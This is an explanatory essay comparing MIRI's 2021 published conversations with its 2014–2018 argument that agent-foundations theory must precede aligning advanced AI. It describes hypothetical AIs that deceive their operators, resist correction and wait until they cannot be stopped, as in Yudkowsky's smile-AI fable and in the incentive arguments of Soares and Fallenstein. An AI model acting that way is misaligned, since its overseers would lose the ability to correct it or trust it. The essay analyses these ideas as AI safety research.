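# Did MIRI's 2021 conversations restate or revise its earlier case for theory first?

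## What the 2021 conversations were and how they can be compared with earlier texts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, co-founded it in 2000 under another name. From 2014 to 2018 its researchers argued that someone had to clear up basic mathematical confusions about agents before anyone could reliably align an advanced AI. In autumn 2021 they debated their outlook at length, mostly in chat rooms, with researchers who expected to work on AI built much as companies already build it. MIRI then published the logs. Judging whether MIRI's side restated or revised the older argument requires comparing these logs with the earlier texts, and the logs are an unusual kind of text to use in such a comparison.

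Aligning an AI means making it pursue what its developers intend, even once it is too capable for them to check or overrule. Much of the difficulty comes from deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems. Developers adjust millions or billions of numbers in a network until its outputs score well in training, rather than writing the rules it follows. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah (2022), then at the AI company DeepMind, summarised Yudkowsky's worry that developers select for systems that do impressive things, but that this selection does not constrain the goals those systems' plans serve.

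Prosaic alignment is Paul Christiano's name for research on how to align advanced AI, assuming that developers will build it with something much like today's deep learning. Researchers who do this work may welcome a theory of agents, but they proceed without one.

### The logs

Three people from MIRI took part: Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares, who ran the institute and moderated. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, the series' contents page, gives affiliations for most of the others: Shah at DeepMind, Richard Ngo by then at OpenAI, Christiano at the Alignment Research Center, Ajeya Cotra at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and Carl Shulman at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds work on AI risk, also contributed.

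MIRI's index groups the material into three parts. Part one begins on September 5, 2021 and consists mostly of Ngo questioning Yudkowsky about how hard alignment is. It also includes comments by Tallinn, as well as Yudkowsky's running commentary on "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano's 2018 essay on how abruptly AI will transform the world. Christiano and Yudkowsky dominate part two, which is about forecasting. It also includes a fictional dialogue Yudkowsky wrote against Cotra's method of predicting when advanced AI will arrive, and an essay Karnofsky wrote in reply in December. In part three, Ngo sets out his own case and finishes his exchange with Yudkowsky. Part three also contains the end of Christiano's exchange with Yudkowsky, in late November, and Shah's debate with Yudkowsky from November 6 to 14.

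MIRI (2021) posted the "Takeoff Speeds" log on November 22, 2021, and the last logs came out on February 28, 2022, the day before MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced them. One commenter in the closing discussion, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, put their total length at 198,846 words.

The editors changed little. In the preface to Ngo and Yudkowsky's first log, they report fixing typos and a handful of confusing sentences, adding links and paragraph breaks, and moving some messages so that the conversation flows. They removed only the names of people who preferred not to appear. Bensinger, who also took part in the conversations, did most of this work. *2021 MIRI Conversations* lists him as editor, with Matthew Graves helping on the formatting. Readers still need to check the dates, because some of the texts combine material written at different times. The log that begins on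 September 5 opens with remarks that Yudkowsky wrote on November 6, and Ngo's essay of September 25 includes other people's comments on an earlier draft as well as comments from October.

For context, Yudkowsky had answered questions from invited guests in an earlier session, held in early September in a chat room that hid the guests' names from him and from MIRI. MIRI (2021) published a partly redacted transcript on November 11. Yudkowsky told the guests that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he blamed technical difficulties more than failures of coordination. When one of them asked how he would redeploy researchers if he could dictate their work, he first replied that he did not know.

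### Expected utility and pivotal acts

The participants lean on two notions that a newcomer needs. The expected utility of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a. U is the agent's utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Suppose a farmer values a wheat harvest at 40 whatever the weather, and a grape harvest at 100 in a dry year and 0 in a wet one. If the chance of a dry year is 0.5, grapes have an expected utility of 50 and the farmer does better to plant them. If the chance is 0.3, their expected utility drops to 30 and wheat is the better choice. The numbers measure preference, not money, so a farmer whom one bad season would ruin might value grapes in a wet year at far below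 zero. How far this picture applies to real AI systems was in dispute. When Ngo and Yudkowsky began their second conversation, their list of topics included what Yudkowsky meant by utility functions.

In the 2021 conversations, a pivotal act is an action strong enough to stop anyone later from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky told Ngo he thought somebody would have to perform one. Once artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with abilities about as broad as a human's) becomes possible, he expected at best three months to two years to pass before too many groups had it for all of them to show restraint, so somebody would have to end the danger within that time. He argued that if people could do this without an AGI's help, they could do it today, and he knew of no such act.

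Yudkowsky's stock example of a pivotal act was to have an AI build self-replicating microscopic machines and use them only to melt all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He was not proposing this. He told Ngo that the example had roughly the right power and was about as far outside acceptable politics as the act he had in mind, which he did not disclose. The notion of a pivotal act matters because it set a minimum for how capable a proposed AI had to be. When Ngo described an AI that seemed safe, Yudkowsky would ask what anyone could do with it that would save the world. He allowed that if some pivotal act needed only machine-checkable proofs of theorems, research towards it would take priority over everything else, but he could not think of such an act.

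### Where the participants stood

Yudkowsky opened by calling alignment "really actually quite extremely difficult". He replied to Ngo that an AI strong enough for a pivotal act would have to search through possible plans for those with high-scoring outcomes. He calls this consequentialism (unrelated here to the ethical theory) and considers it very dangerous by default. Soares broadly shared this outlook and said alignment requires "a very unnatural sort of object", a plan that gets round every obstacle except the humans who want to change it. Bensinger agreed with most of Yudkowsky's picture, but in *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment* (2021) he objected to readers who heard "very dire" and concluded "hopeless".

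Ngo granted that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs seems very hard. He doubted that people would face that task alone, since AIs would by then be doing most of the work. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he expected AIs to surpass people at theorem-proving, programming and many kinds of science before they became general enough to be a mortal danger. He assigned most of his probability of catastrophe to systems that developers train by trial and error on open-ended goals.

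Christiano expected AI to develop the way cars and semiconductors did, improving steadily, and more predictably as more people work on it. But when Yudkowsky asked him, in a conversation with Cotra, whether AI or bioengineering worried him more, Christiano chose AI, because he saw misaligned AI as a disaster that people avoid only by deliberate effort. He added that this concern has almost nothing to do with how fast AI takes off. Cotra spent much of the conversation working out where the two men differed. Her best account of the difference was that Christiano expects the big innovations to come early, while the products are still crude, followed by a long period of scaling up and routine adjustment.

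Shah declared "violent agreement" that consequentialist reasoning is scary and that people will build systems that do it. But he was more hopeful than Yudkowsky. He thought that partial safeguards might hold until AI was capable enough for a pivotal act, that an AI's goals might turn out good enough without much effort, and that people would coordinate to avoid some of the worst risks.

The remaining three had smaller parts. Shulman argued about economic trends and the chip supply chain. Karnofsky replied that Cotra's forecasting method gives a soft upper bound on when AGI will arrive rather than a point estimate. Tallinn, in his log with Yudkowsky and Soares, gave some probability to a "slow motion doom", arguing that an AI would maximise its chance of winning rather than its speed. He and Yudkowsky disagreed less than this suggests, since Yudkowsky thought the slow part would be invisible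 to humans.

### Why the logs are awkward evidence

People in a chat room answer whatever the other person has just doubted. In the November remarks that open the first log, Yudkowsky asked readers not to report any of his replies as his main idea or key point, but to write "Eliezer replied that" instead. He explained that everyone comes to him with different sticking points, and the conversation changes drastically with them. Earlier, he had to argue that superintelligence was possible at all, or that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal. By 2021 the people he talked to mostly accepted both and objected to something else.

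Yudkowsky had to repeat the request almost immediately. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) reproduces the emails in which Shah proposed to summarise Yudkowsky's "main argument" and Yudkowsky objected that he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions. Shah changed the wording to "His argument in this dialogue" in the published summary. He also asked whether this was one of several independent arguments for doom, so that refuting it would change almost nothing, the central argument with some emphases meant for Ngo, or something Yudkowsky seldom thought about that happened to come up. Anyone comparing the logs with older texts needs to know this, but the answer is unknown for most of Yudkowsky's replies.

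The same emails show how much Yudkowsky's wording could vary even when his opinion had perhaps not changed. Shah's draft said Yudkowsky thought it "plausible, but unlikely" that fairly safe AIs could do alignment research better than people. Yudkowsky struck this out as "just not plausible". Shah then pointed to an earlier comment in which Yudkowsky ranked the idea "among the more plausible advance-specified miracles". The two remarks are compatible, since an idea can be more plausible than other miracles and still be very unlikely, but each remark read alone would give a rather different impression of his view.

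Yudkowsky's examples can also be misread. In his commentary on "Takeoff Speeds", he described an AI that secretly redesigns itself, and he warned that people tend to think his whole worldview depends on a scenario like this. He meant it as a counterexample to one step in Christiano's argument, so any scenario where the premise held but the conclusion failed would have worked. Yudkowsky and Christiano later debated live, and Shah thought they mostly talked past each other.

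The absence of an old claim from the logs is also weak evidence that Yudkowsky had dropped it. He may have thought it dangerous to explain, or nobody may have asked. He told Ngo that he would not list in public what current systems lack for general intelligence, even if doing so would win him the debate, because he did not want to help anyone build it.

### Four ways a later statement can relate to an earlier one

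MIRI's index sends readers of the logs to older material as background, so the comparison is one that MIRI itself invited. A statement from 2021 can do any of four things with an earlier claim:

- (a) *Repeat it.* The speaker makes the same claim about the same kind of system, on the same grounds, and a fair paraphrase of one passage would do for the other. Shared vocabulary is not enough, because people keep words while changing what they mean by them.
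- (b) *Keep it, with different reasons or emphasis.* The conclusion stands, but the speaker supports it with a premise that is missing from the earlier text, or lets an old premise go. A new premise is decent evidence. A new emphasis is weak evidence in a chat, unless it recurs with several partners or in something the speaker wrote unprompted.
- (c) *Narrow or widen it.* The speaker changes which systems the claim covers, how capable they must be, or how likely the outcome is. If someone once made a claim about all advanced AI and now makes it only about AI strong enough for a pivotal act, that is a narrower claim, however similar it sounds.
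- (d) *Replace it.* The two claims cannot both be true, or the speaker announces a change of mind. Ngo did so when he admitted that his view of language models "loses points for being post-hoc", since he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before OpenAI's GPT models appeared.

The borders are not sharp, particularly between (b) and (c), and vagueness biases the comparison towards (a), because a vague enough early claim will seem to contain almost any later one. Ngo made a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's theory of consequentialism. When Yudkowsky told him that the theory predicted some fact, Ngo could not tell whether it was definite enough to predict anything, and he asked for advance predictions to help separate real predictions from explanations made up afterwards. It is therefore safer to write down what the author committed to in the earlier text before looking at how the author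 interpreted it in 2021.

Yudkowsky's later account of what he meant can't replace comparing the texts. He surely knows better than anyone what he meant, but he would be relying on memory, and he has a stake in having been right. The logs contain a small example of him misremembering a text. Yudkowsky recalled that the roboticist Hans Moravec, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, had predicted human-level machines around 2010 or 2012, while Christiano thought the date was about 2030. In the passage that Christiano and colleagues found, Moravec expected $10 million supercomputers to have enough computing power before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to have it by 2030. Yudkowsky guessed that he had dismissed the later date as foolish when he first read it, which would explain why he remembered only the earlier one.

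In that case he was recalling someone else's book after many years, but he also seems to have misstated his own estimate after nine days. On September 25 he wrote that keeping other countries from leading in AI would take the United States and China something "closer to WW1 levels of effort". On October 4, after Shulman had pointed out how few companies can make advanced chips, he wrote that he had updated and that a lock on AI chips might need only First World War levels of cooperation "instead of WW2". He may have had a slightly different measure in mind or used the labels loosely, but a reader who saw only the second comment would wrongly conclude that his earlier estimate had been Second World War levels. The papers and talks from around 2014, and the objections colleagues raised to them at the time, are better evidence of what MIRI's researchers meant then than later recollections are.

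## The argument for theory first as MIRI made it from 2014 to 2018

MIRI set out the argument at length in December 2014 in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. They asked how to build an AI that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to specify good goals, and how to make the AI cooperate when its programmers correct their mistakes. Six papers on separate problems supported the agenda, including one on corrigibility, an AI's disposition to let its operators correct it or shut it down. Soares and Fallenstein later revised the text for a book due in 2017. In an update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI explained that a new title beginning "Agent Foundations" would help readers tell this agenda apart from a second one on machine learning.

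Soares made the case less formally in *MIRI's Approach*, an essay that MIRI (2015) published in July. Yudkowsky gave his version in a talk at Stanford University in May 2016, and MIRI's *AI Alignment* is an abridged transcript of it. In October 2018 he published a fictional dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem*. Two other MIRI researchers, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, released *Embedded Agency* the same year. It is a survey of open problems, which they turned into a paper in 2019 and updated in 2020. These authors shared most of their premises, but some drew stronger conclusions than others.

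### What the theory was supposed to supply

In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which varies designs at random and keeps the best, to produce an oscillator on a circuit board. One design lacked the capacitors that a human engineer would use. Instead, it used the board's tracks as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Soares and Fallenstein took this as a warning about testing. The algorithm could not have found this design in a simulation that left out radio waves, so a team that tested only in simulation would not have known what the algorithm might do on real hardware.

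An AI more intelligent than its makers could find far stranger solutions, some of them catastrophic. Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted a precise statement of the problem the system has to solve and an explanation of why this particular system will solve it, not just good test results and a feeling that it would keep behaving well. They thought researchers could start defining the problem at once, although nobody can explain why a system works before someone has designed it.

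Soares compared MIRI's theory to probability theory, which AI designers use constantly although none of them builds a perfect probabilistic reasoner. Nobody at MIRI expected to run its theory as a program either. Probability theory lets designers state what a method assumes and prove where it will fail. For example, they can check whether a learning system gives some possibility a starting probability of zero, because the system could then never learn that the possibility is true. Soares conceded that neural network researchers "could probably have gotten quite far" without probability theory, but he expected they would have had a harder time designing highly reliable algorithms. His comparison therefore supports the claim that theory helps with reliability, but not that reliability is impossible without it.

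### Why unlimited computing power would not remove the confusion

Soares chose research problems by asking what people would still be unable to do if the task were much easier. His main example in *MIRI's Approach* is programming a computer the size of Jupiter with the sole goal of maximizing the amount of diamond in the universe. The computer has internet access and robotic factories, and it may take apart anything to get carbon. Soares argued that people still would not know what program to write.

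Some problems can be solved with this much computing power. One example is getting high scores from an indestructible box that displays pictures and questions about them, then scores the answers. A program could treat every possible computer program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about how the box works. It would discard those that contradict what the box has done so far and give shorter ones more weight. Then it would choose the answers that the remaining hypotheses predict will score best. AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, applies the same idea to every environment that a computer could simulate, giving a hypothesis ℓ bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ). No real computer can run AIXI, but it defines exactly what a solution would do.

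Making diamond the goal is harder because no box provides a score. The program would have to look inside each hypothesis, find the carbon atoms and count those bonded to four others. But each hypothesis is an arbitrary program that produces predictions, and it may contain nothing the machine could recognise as an atom. The problem recurs whenever the machine's model of physics improves, since it then has to find the same diamond among protons and electrons, or in quantum fields. Adding a box that scores the machine on its diamond output would not help much because, unless the box really is indestructible, the highest-scoring plan is probably to open it and change the score.

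Yudkowsky turned this into a general test. If people know how to solve a problem with unlimited computation, they need only faster algorithms, though finding them may take decades. But "if we can't solve it with unbounded computation," he argued, "we are confused." He also thought the exercise made proposals easier to criticize. People can evade every objection to a proposal that relies on an unspecified learning algorithm, whereas a proposal that assumes unlimited computing power can be simple enough to write on a whiteboard and refute.

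In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) tried to locate the confusion by contrasting Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei affects the game only through the controller and sees it only on the screen. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. AIXI is an agent of this kind. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she cannot store even one complete hypothesis about it. She is made of the same material as everything else, so the world may change her or contain copies of her. Her next action is also one of the facts she is reasoning about. More computing power would not put Emmy in Alexei's position, because her larger computer would still be part of the world.

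The test is good at exposing a missing definition, but it does not show that developers need the definition before they can build something safe. To argue that, MIRI's researchers also needed the premise that practical methods would fail.

### Why trial and error seemed unreliable

Soares called extensive testing "essential, but not sufficient". Yudkowsky explained why with a fable, which he said he did not mean as the most likely outcome. Programmers build an AI to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can do this only by making people happy. Once it is more capable, it thinks of injecting them with heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for administering drugs. After another upgrade, it thinks of altering people's brains to release their own opiates, which the penalty does not cover. By now it understands that the programmers would object and change its goals, so it behaves reassuringly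 until they can no longer stop it.

In this story, the AI passes every test but then changes, so the tests were of a different system. Yudkowsky compared this to drawing balls from one barrel and then from another, where statistics from the first guarantee nothing about the second. He added that developers may have only one try, as with a space probe that engineers cannot reach once its radio link fails.

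Demski and Garrabrant show mathematically that a record of good behaviour cannot by itself prove that a program is safe. Suppose someone wants a program that prints 1 forever, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and the tester cannot read the code. Some programs of length L print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. Let BB(L) be the longest that any of them takes to print a 0. To be completely sure of an unknown program of length L, the tester has to watch it print BB(L) ones. BB(L) is a version of the Busy Beaver function, which eventually outgrows every function that a computer can calculate, so the wait is impossibly long even for fairly short programs. The result is limited to programs chosen without restriction and a tester who can only watch, and Demski and Garrabrant grant that short programs deserve somewhat more trust.

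Two more premises countered the obvious alternatives to theory first. Soares and Fallenstein doubted that ordinary AI research would produce the theory, because developers might reach superintelligence with methods that work for reasons nobody quite understands. They also thought it unsafe to leave the problem to an AI, since an AI with reasons to deceive its programmers is a poor choice to design an AI that lacks such reasons. They still allowed for some delegation. If people could trust the research of early smarter-than-human systems, those systems could do much of the later work, so humans had to solve only what a minimal reliable system required.

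One early reader, in the discussion *MIRI's technical research agenda* on the forum LessWrong, doubted that anyone could work out a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed. The reader expected safety and capability to develop together, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. MIRI's premises do not fully answer this objection. They explain why tests on a weak system cannot show that a stronger one is safe, but a prototype can still suggest the right concepts. Yudkowsky accepted part of the point in 2016, when he said that a field also makes progress if people can run the code, but he thought nobody would be able to run a thinking, self-modifying agent for a while.

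### Chess before computers, rockets before calculus

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a machine that appeared to play chess. He correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside, partly because he believed no machine could play chess. He argued that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while a chess opponent may do anything. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by following every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game, then working backwards to find the move that does best against the best replies. No computer can search all those sequences, and none beat the world champion until Deep Blue did in 1997. Deep Blue's programmers had to use shortcuts, but they knew the shortcuts were supposed to approximate the full search.

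Soares and Fallenstein told this story in the agenda, and both Soares and Yudkowsky retold it later. It is a good example of how an intelligent person can mistake his own confusion for an impossibility, and how an algorithm that nobody can run can clear up that confusion. It is weaker evidence that theory must come first when mistakes are dangerous, because someone who writes a bad chess program can lose some games and try again. Nobody needed Shannon's theory to avert a disaster. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that "in many cases, application has preceded theory", and they limited their claim to applications where mistakes can cost lives.

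The rocket analogy deals directly with danger. Soares used it first, crediting Yudkowsky with the idea, in MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, published on the last day of 2015. MIRI published Yudkowsky's own version, a dialogue, in 2018. Both men imagine a world that has aircraft but no calculus or theory of gravity. In the dialogue, Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, and Alfonso cannot see why her colleagues study how to fire an ideal cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever.

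With Newton's physics the answer takes one line. The ball stays up if gravity bends its path exactly as fast as the ground curves away, which happens when

v² / R = g

where v is the ball's speed, R the Earth's radius and g the acceleration due to gravity. The speed comes to about 7.9 kilometres per second. Beth knows that no one will travel to the Moon by cannon. Her point is that people who could really plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. When Alfonso objects that her mathematics would not improve any actual rocket, she tells him several times that he is drawing too straight a line from the research to future designs.

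The analogy depends heavily on whether a pilot can correct a rocket's course in flight. Alfonso proposes to aim roughly at the Moon and steer on the way. Beth replies that steering fins may stop working at great heights, so a pilot can adjust a good course but cannot rescue a bad one. He asks why, and she moves on without answering. For rockets, the reason is that fins need air to push against. The corresponding claim about AI is that people will be unable to correct a powerful system once its goals are badly wrong. Yudkowsky had argued for this in the Stanford talk, but in the dialogue he takes it for granted, and a reader who doubts it has little reason to accept the analogy.

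### One problem from the agenda: the probability of unchecked arithmetic

Calculus appears in the dialogue as the unsolved problem of "logical undiscreteness". The name is a joke about logical uncertainty, one of the agenda's main problems. That problem is how to reason about statements that are already either true or false when the reasoner has not had time to work out which.

Someone who has not checked whether 1,000,003 is prime can still estimate the probability that it is. About one number in fourteen near a million is prime, so 7% is a sensible first estimate. The number is odd, which doubles the estimate to about 14%, because half of all numbers are even and almost none of those are prime. It is also not a multiple of 3 or 5, which raises the estimate to about 27%. This is good reasoning, and anyone short of time would do something similar.

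It also breaks the rules of probability, which require B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. The axioms of arithmetic imply that 1,000,003 is prime, so anyone certain of the axioms should give that statement a probability of 1 before doing any division. Standard probability theory describes a logically omniscient reasoner, one who already knows every consequence of its beliefs. Soares and Fallenstein gave the contrasting example of an elaborate machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A person may know exactly how the machine works and still be unable to say where the ball will come out, because tracing its path takes too long. An AI that predicts the consequences of a plan is nearly always in this position.

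The usual argument for obeying the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. This argument causes trouble when the bets are about mathematics. A person who thinks there is a 27% chance that 1,000,003 is prime should be willing to sell, for 27 cents, a ticket that pays one dollar if it is. Someone who has checked by division that the number is prime can buy the ticket and make a certain profit of 73 cents. Checking one small number is easy, but arithmetic has infinitely many theorems, so there will always be some that somebody else has worked out first.

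Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out a natural repair, which is to count as possible everything that nobody has refuted yet and cross possibilities off as proofs come in. In any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, there are statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute, and no computer program can fill in all the gaps consistently. Demski and Garrabrant explain that, similarly, no program can assign probabilities that respect every consequence of such axioms. A real reasoner therefore has to start from probabilities that are inconsistent somewhere. If it simply updates them on each new proof, its beliefs can swing wildly instead of approaching reasonable values.

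So researchers needed some other standard of good reasoning. One idea was to require protection against bets that guarantee a loss only if somebody could find those bets by a quick calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues used this idea in 2016 in a method they called logical induction. This was presumably the "major breakthrough in logical uncertainty" that MIRI had promised that July in *New paper* (2016), although Demski and Garrabrant later described it more modestly as an early attempt. Logical induction provided a proposed definition of good reasoning under limited time, the kind of result the agenda had asked for.

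The link to safety is less obvious, and Soares explained it in two different ways. In the agenda, he and Fallenstein wrote that a highly reliable AI must itself reason reliably under logical uncertainty. A year later, in the essay on rockets, he admitted that an AI unable to reason about mathematics sounds more useless than dangerous, and said that MIRI was not picturing a disaster caused by that inability. He said the problem was that the best theory of rational agents described only omniscient ones, so nobody could use it to analyse a system that someone might build.

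### Useful, the best use of a small group's time, or indispensable

Someone who accepts all these premises could still draw any of three conclusions: that theory is useful, that it is the best thing for a small group to work on, or that nobody can reliably align an advanced AI without it.

All the authors held that theory is useful. The introduction to MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a web page that collects the agenda and its supporting papers, contains little beyond this claim. It describes the research as tools and theory "most likely to be useful" to later engineers.

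In *MIRI's Approach*, Soares argued mainly about how a small group could best use its time. MIRI looked for problems that mathematicians could already work on, that few other people were studying, and that nobody could safely leave to a machine. His conclusion about which problems to choose depends on what everyone else is doing, so it could become false without any change in the theory. For example, in the agenda, MIRI calls program verification "absolutely crucial" but omits it because many researchers were already working on it. From July 2016, MIRI planned to spend only about half its research time on the older agenda. Soares also expected solutions to these problems to help regardless of what architecture the first intelligent machines had, a riskier claim that he singled out as the controversial part of his argument.

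The agenda contains the plainest early statement that theory is a prerequisite. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein wrote that for applications in which an error could kill people, "it is crucial that the theory come first". The revised text, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), changed this to "certain theoretical insights", but its introduction adds that aligned systems have "theoretical prerequisites" that misaligned ones lack. The later version therefore calls for less theory but states more openly that it is necessary. Even in 2014 Soares and Fallenstein asked for enough understanding of the obstacles to justify confidence in a system, not for complete theories of decision-making or logical uncertainty.

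In the essay on rockets, Soares again used the word "prerequisite", this time for knowing how to aim. But he also wrote that MIRI's way of studying alignment was not the only one, just as someone planning a trip to the Moon might consider a space elevator. He saw no need to halt a space programme until physicists had a perfect theory of gravity.

Yudkowsky went furthest, in a fictional dialogue between Beth and Alfonso. Beth says that a proposal which merely sounds plausible has "a roughly 0% chance" of reaching the Moon, while one that seems extremely solid and well understood has perhaps an 85% chance in good conditions. On this view, rigorous understanding is indispensable or nearly so. Beth is much less sure that her institute has picked the right problems. She says that solving the cannonball problem might reveal something fundamental, then adds "Or maybe not!" Yudkowsky gave her institute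 MIRI's initials and had her defend its methods, so it is fair to read her as speaking for him.

Demski and Garrabrant claimed the least. *Embedded Curiosities*, the afterword to the 2018 series, presents the research "as an intellectual puzzle, and not as an instrumental strategy" and leaves aside the long debate over whether AI safety needs these particular insights. It also makes the mild practical claim that building powerful AI while still confused about basic concepts of agency "seems like a bad position to be in", and that ordinary AI research will probably not clear up the confusion.

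This reticence does not show that they had rejected the stronger claim. In a comment under *Embedded Agents*, the opening post, Garrabrant explained that he avoided saying how much of each kind of research the field needs because readers might take it for an official statement from the head of MIRI's agent foundations team. He did say that theoretical research is more likely to help if advanced AI is a long way off. Soares and Fallenstein had expected it to help whether advanced AI arrived in ten years or a hundred. The two views are compatible if theory is indispensable but slow to develop, because people would then need a theory they did not yet have if advanced AI came soon.

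## The case that the 2021 statements repeat the earlier view

Near the end of their conversation on September 8, 2021, Ngo told Yudkowsky that he seemed to have been trying to share two core intuitions for a long time, one about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and so gets better at improving it, and one about consequentialism. Yudkowsky replied that he has "just one view of intelligence" and that people hear him argue about whichever points they resist.

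Yudkowsky told Ngo that in 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson, who saw little point in analysing AIs differently from computer emulations of human brains. Yudkowsky therefore argued from self-improvement, which he considered the clearest case for abilities rising rapidly past the human level. Later he met people who could not see why alignment is hard and who got stuck on consequentialism, so he talked about that. Many of them belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible. Yudkowsky thought he would have ended up explaining something else if Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who dismisses such dangers, had been running that movement.

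If this is right, MIRI's public arguments could have moved from self-improvement to formal agents to consequentialism without anyone changing their mind. Yudkowsky's history leaves out the formal agents, but he had mentioned them earlier that day. He said that to see why an AI resists correction, people need to work through attempts to design one that doesn't, within an expected utility framework. Then, he said, they decide to build something that is good at optimizing but has no explicit utilities, and think they have escaped the problem. On this account, the formal agent was a teaching example, and the lesson applied to anything good at optimizing.

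### Yudkowsky's corrections to Ngo's summaries

On September 10 Ngo summarised the conversation and called consequentialism "the core concept" that people have trouble grasping. Yudkowsky changed this to "a concept", commenting that the list of such concepts seemed endless. He added that he had not needed to think about consequentialism for long to see what follows from it, and that he had said little about it until people started arguing. He also changed "the core skill" to "a core skill". Ngo had called one thought experiment, about an imaginary machine that selects futures with a chosen outcome, "particularly helpful". Yudkowsky changed this to "attempted explanatory" because he doubted that most readers had understood the thought experiment.

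He was puzzled that Ngo kept treating whatever he had just spent a sentence on as "the Key Thing". He offered two explanations, both of which he called uncharitable. One was that this makes MIRI look like a group of eccentrics obsessed with one odd idea. The other was that it lets the other side blame a long disagreement on MIRI overrating a concept, rather than on something they have missed.

Ngo explained his emphasis on September 12, replying that consequentialism had kept coming up in their first debate under the name of "deep problem-solving patterns". He wanted to know what role it played if it wasn't central. Soares wrote in notes the same day that Yudkowsky saw these points as "more like obvious background facts", and that the conversation had lingered on them because many people in the community disagreed. Soares suggested that Ngo repeat this back in his own summary, if he believed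 it. But Soares was Yudkowsky's colleague and had already read his comments, so the notes are good evidence of how Yudkowsky wanted people to read him but add little beyond that.

The corrections concern how central consequentialism was to Yudkowsky, and he withdrew nothing he had said about it. A fact can be too obvious to dwell on and still be essential to an argument. The corrections therefore give a reason not to measure his beliefs by how often he mentions something, but they can't show what he believed in 2014.

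### What he and his colleagues had written before

When a reader of the published log asked where this use of "consequentialist" came from, Bensinger said he thought Yudkowsky had coined it. The earliest example he found was in a 2007 essay, where Yudkowsky described an experiment in which a chimpanzee chooses between two keys. One opens a transparent box containing another key, which opens another box, and so on through five boxes to some food. The other key starts a similar series that leads to nothing. Chimpanzees can learn to choose correctly by working backwards from the food, and Yudkowsky called this consequentialist reasoning. He contrasted it with reinforcement, where an animal has to wait for the consequences before it learns anything. In a sequel he added that natural selection "sort-of reasons consequentially", but only by letting the consequences happen.

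Yudkowsky drew much the same distinctions for Ngo in 2021 as he had in 2007. He explained animal behaviour by evolution together with the rules it had produced, such as learning from success and failure or searching through imagined plans. So he did not invent the concept for the 2021 debate, though he may have stretched the word "consequentialist". In 2007 he knew of no species outside the primates that could manage the trick with the keys, but in 2021 he called a cat "a baby consequentialist" because evolution and experience had tuned many parts of its brain towards catching mice. The passages Bensinger quoted are about biology and contain no claim that this kind of reasoning would make an AI dangerous.

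Soares provides a closer match. Bensinger, in *Comment on decision theory*, a 2018 post that repeats something he had written on social media the year before, quotes Soares's description of "the whole AI problem". Let f be a function that takes an AI's next action and returns a number for how good the universe is if the AI takes that action. The problem is to find an action a that makes f(a) large. In 2021 Yudkowsky described the kind of problem he had in mind as a search for inputs. One function turns each input into a result, another scores the result, and the search is for an input with a high score. If r is the function that gives the result and s is the one that scores it, then

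f(a) = s(r(a))

and the two descriptions are the same. The two men used this picture for different purposes. Soares wanted to explain why MIRI needed a theory of logical uncertainty, to carry out the search, and a theory of decisions, to say what "if the AI takes that action" means. Yudkowsky wanted to explain why abilities that look separate, such as proving theorems and taking over the world, have so much in common.

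The argument about danger is as clear a case of repetition as any in the comparison. In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that there is no reason to expect an AI to have a human lust for power. But nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, a point they credited to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. By default, a superintelligent agent would therefore have incentives to take resources that people are using, deceive its operators and resist their attempts to change it. In 2021, Yudkowsky made the same argument to Ngo about an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips. If killing its programmers would lead to more paperclips, he said, that is "a fact about reality, not a fact about paperclip maximizers". In both versions, the danger comes from what it takes to achieve goals in the world and doesn't depend on the AI having humanlike motives.

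Soares and Fallenstein explained in 2014 why MIRI's researchers gave so much space to idealised agents, which may seem odd if the researchers already believed all this. They said that, of the challenges they listed, getting an AI to pursue its goals reliably raised the most questions that researchers could already work on. They granted that a more intuitive list might emphasise constraining AIs or teaching them values more. Unlike Yudkowsky's explanation, theirs depends on which problems were ready for mathematicians, not on what an audience doubted. It supports continuity somewhat better because they gave it before the 2021 conversations.

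### Why MIRI studied decision theory

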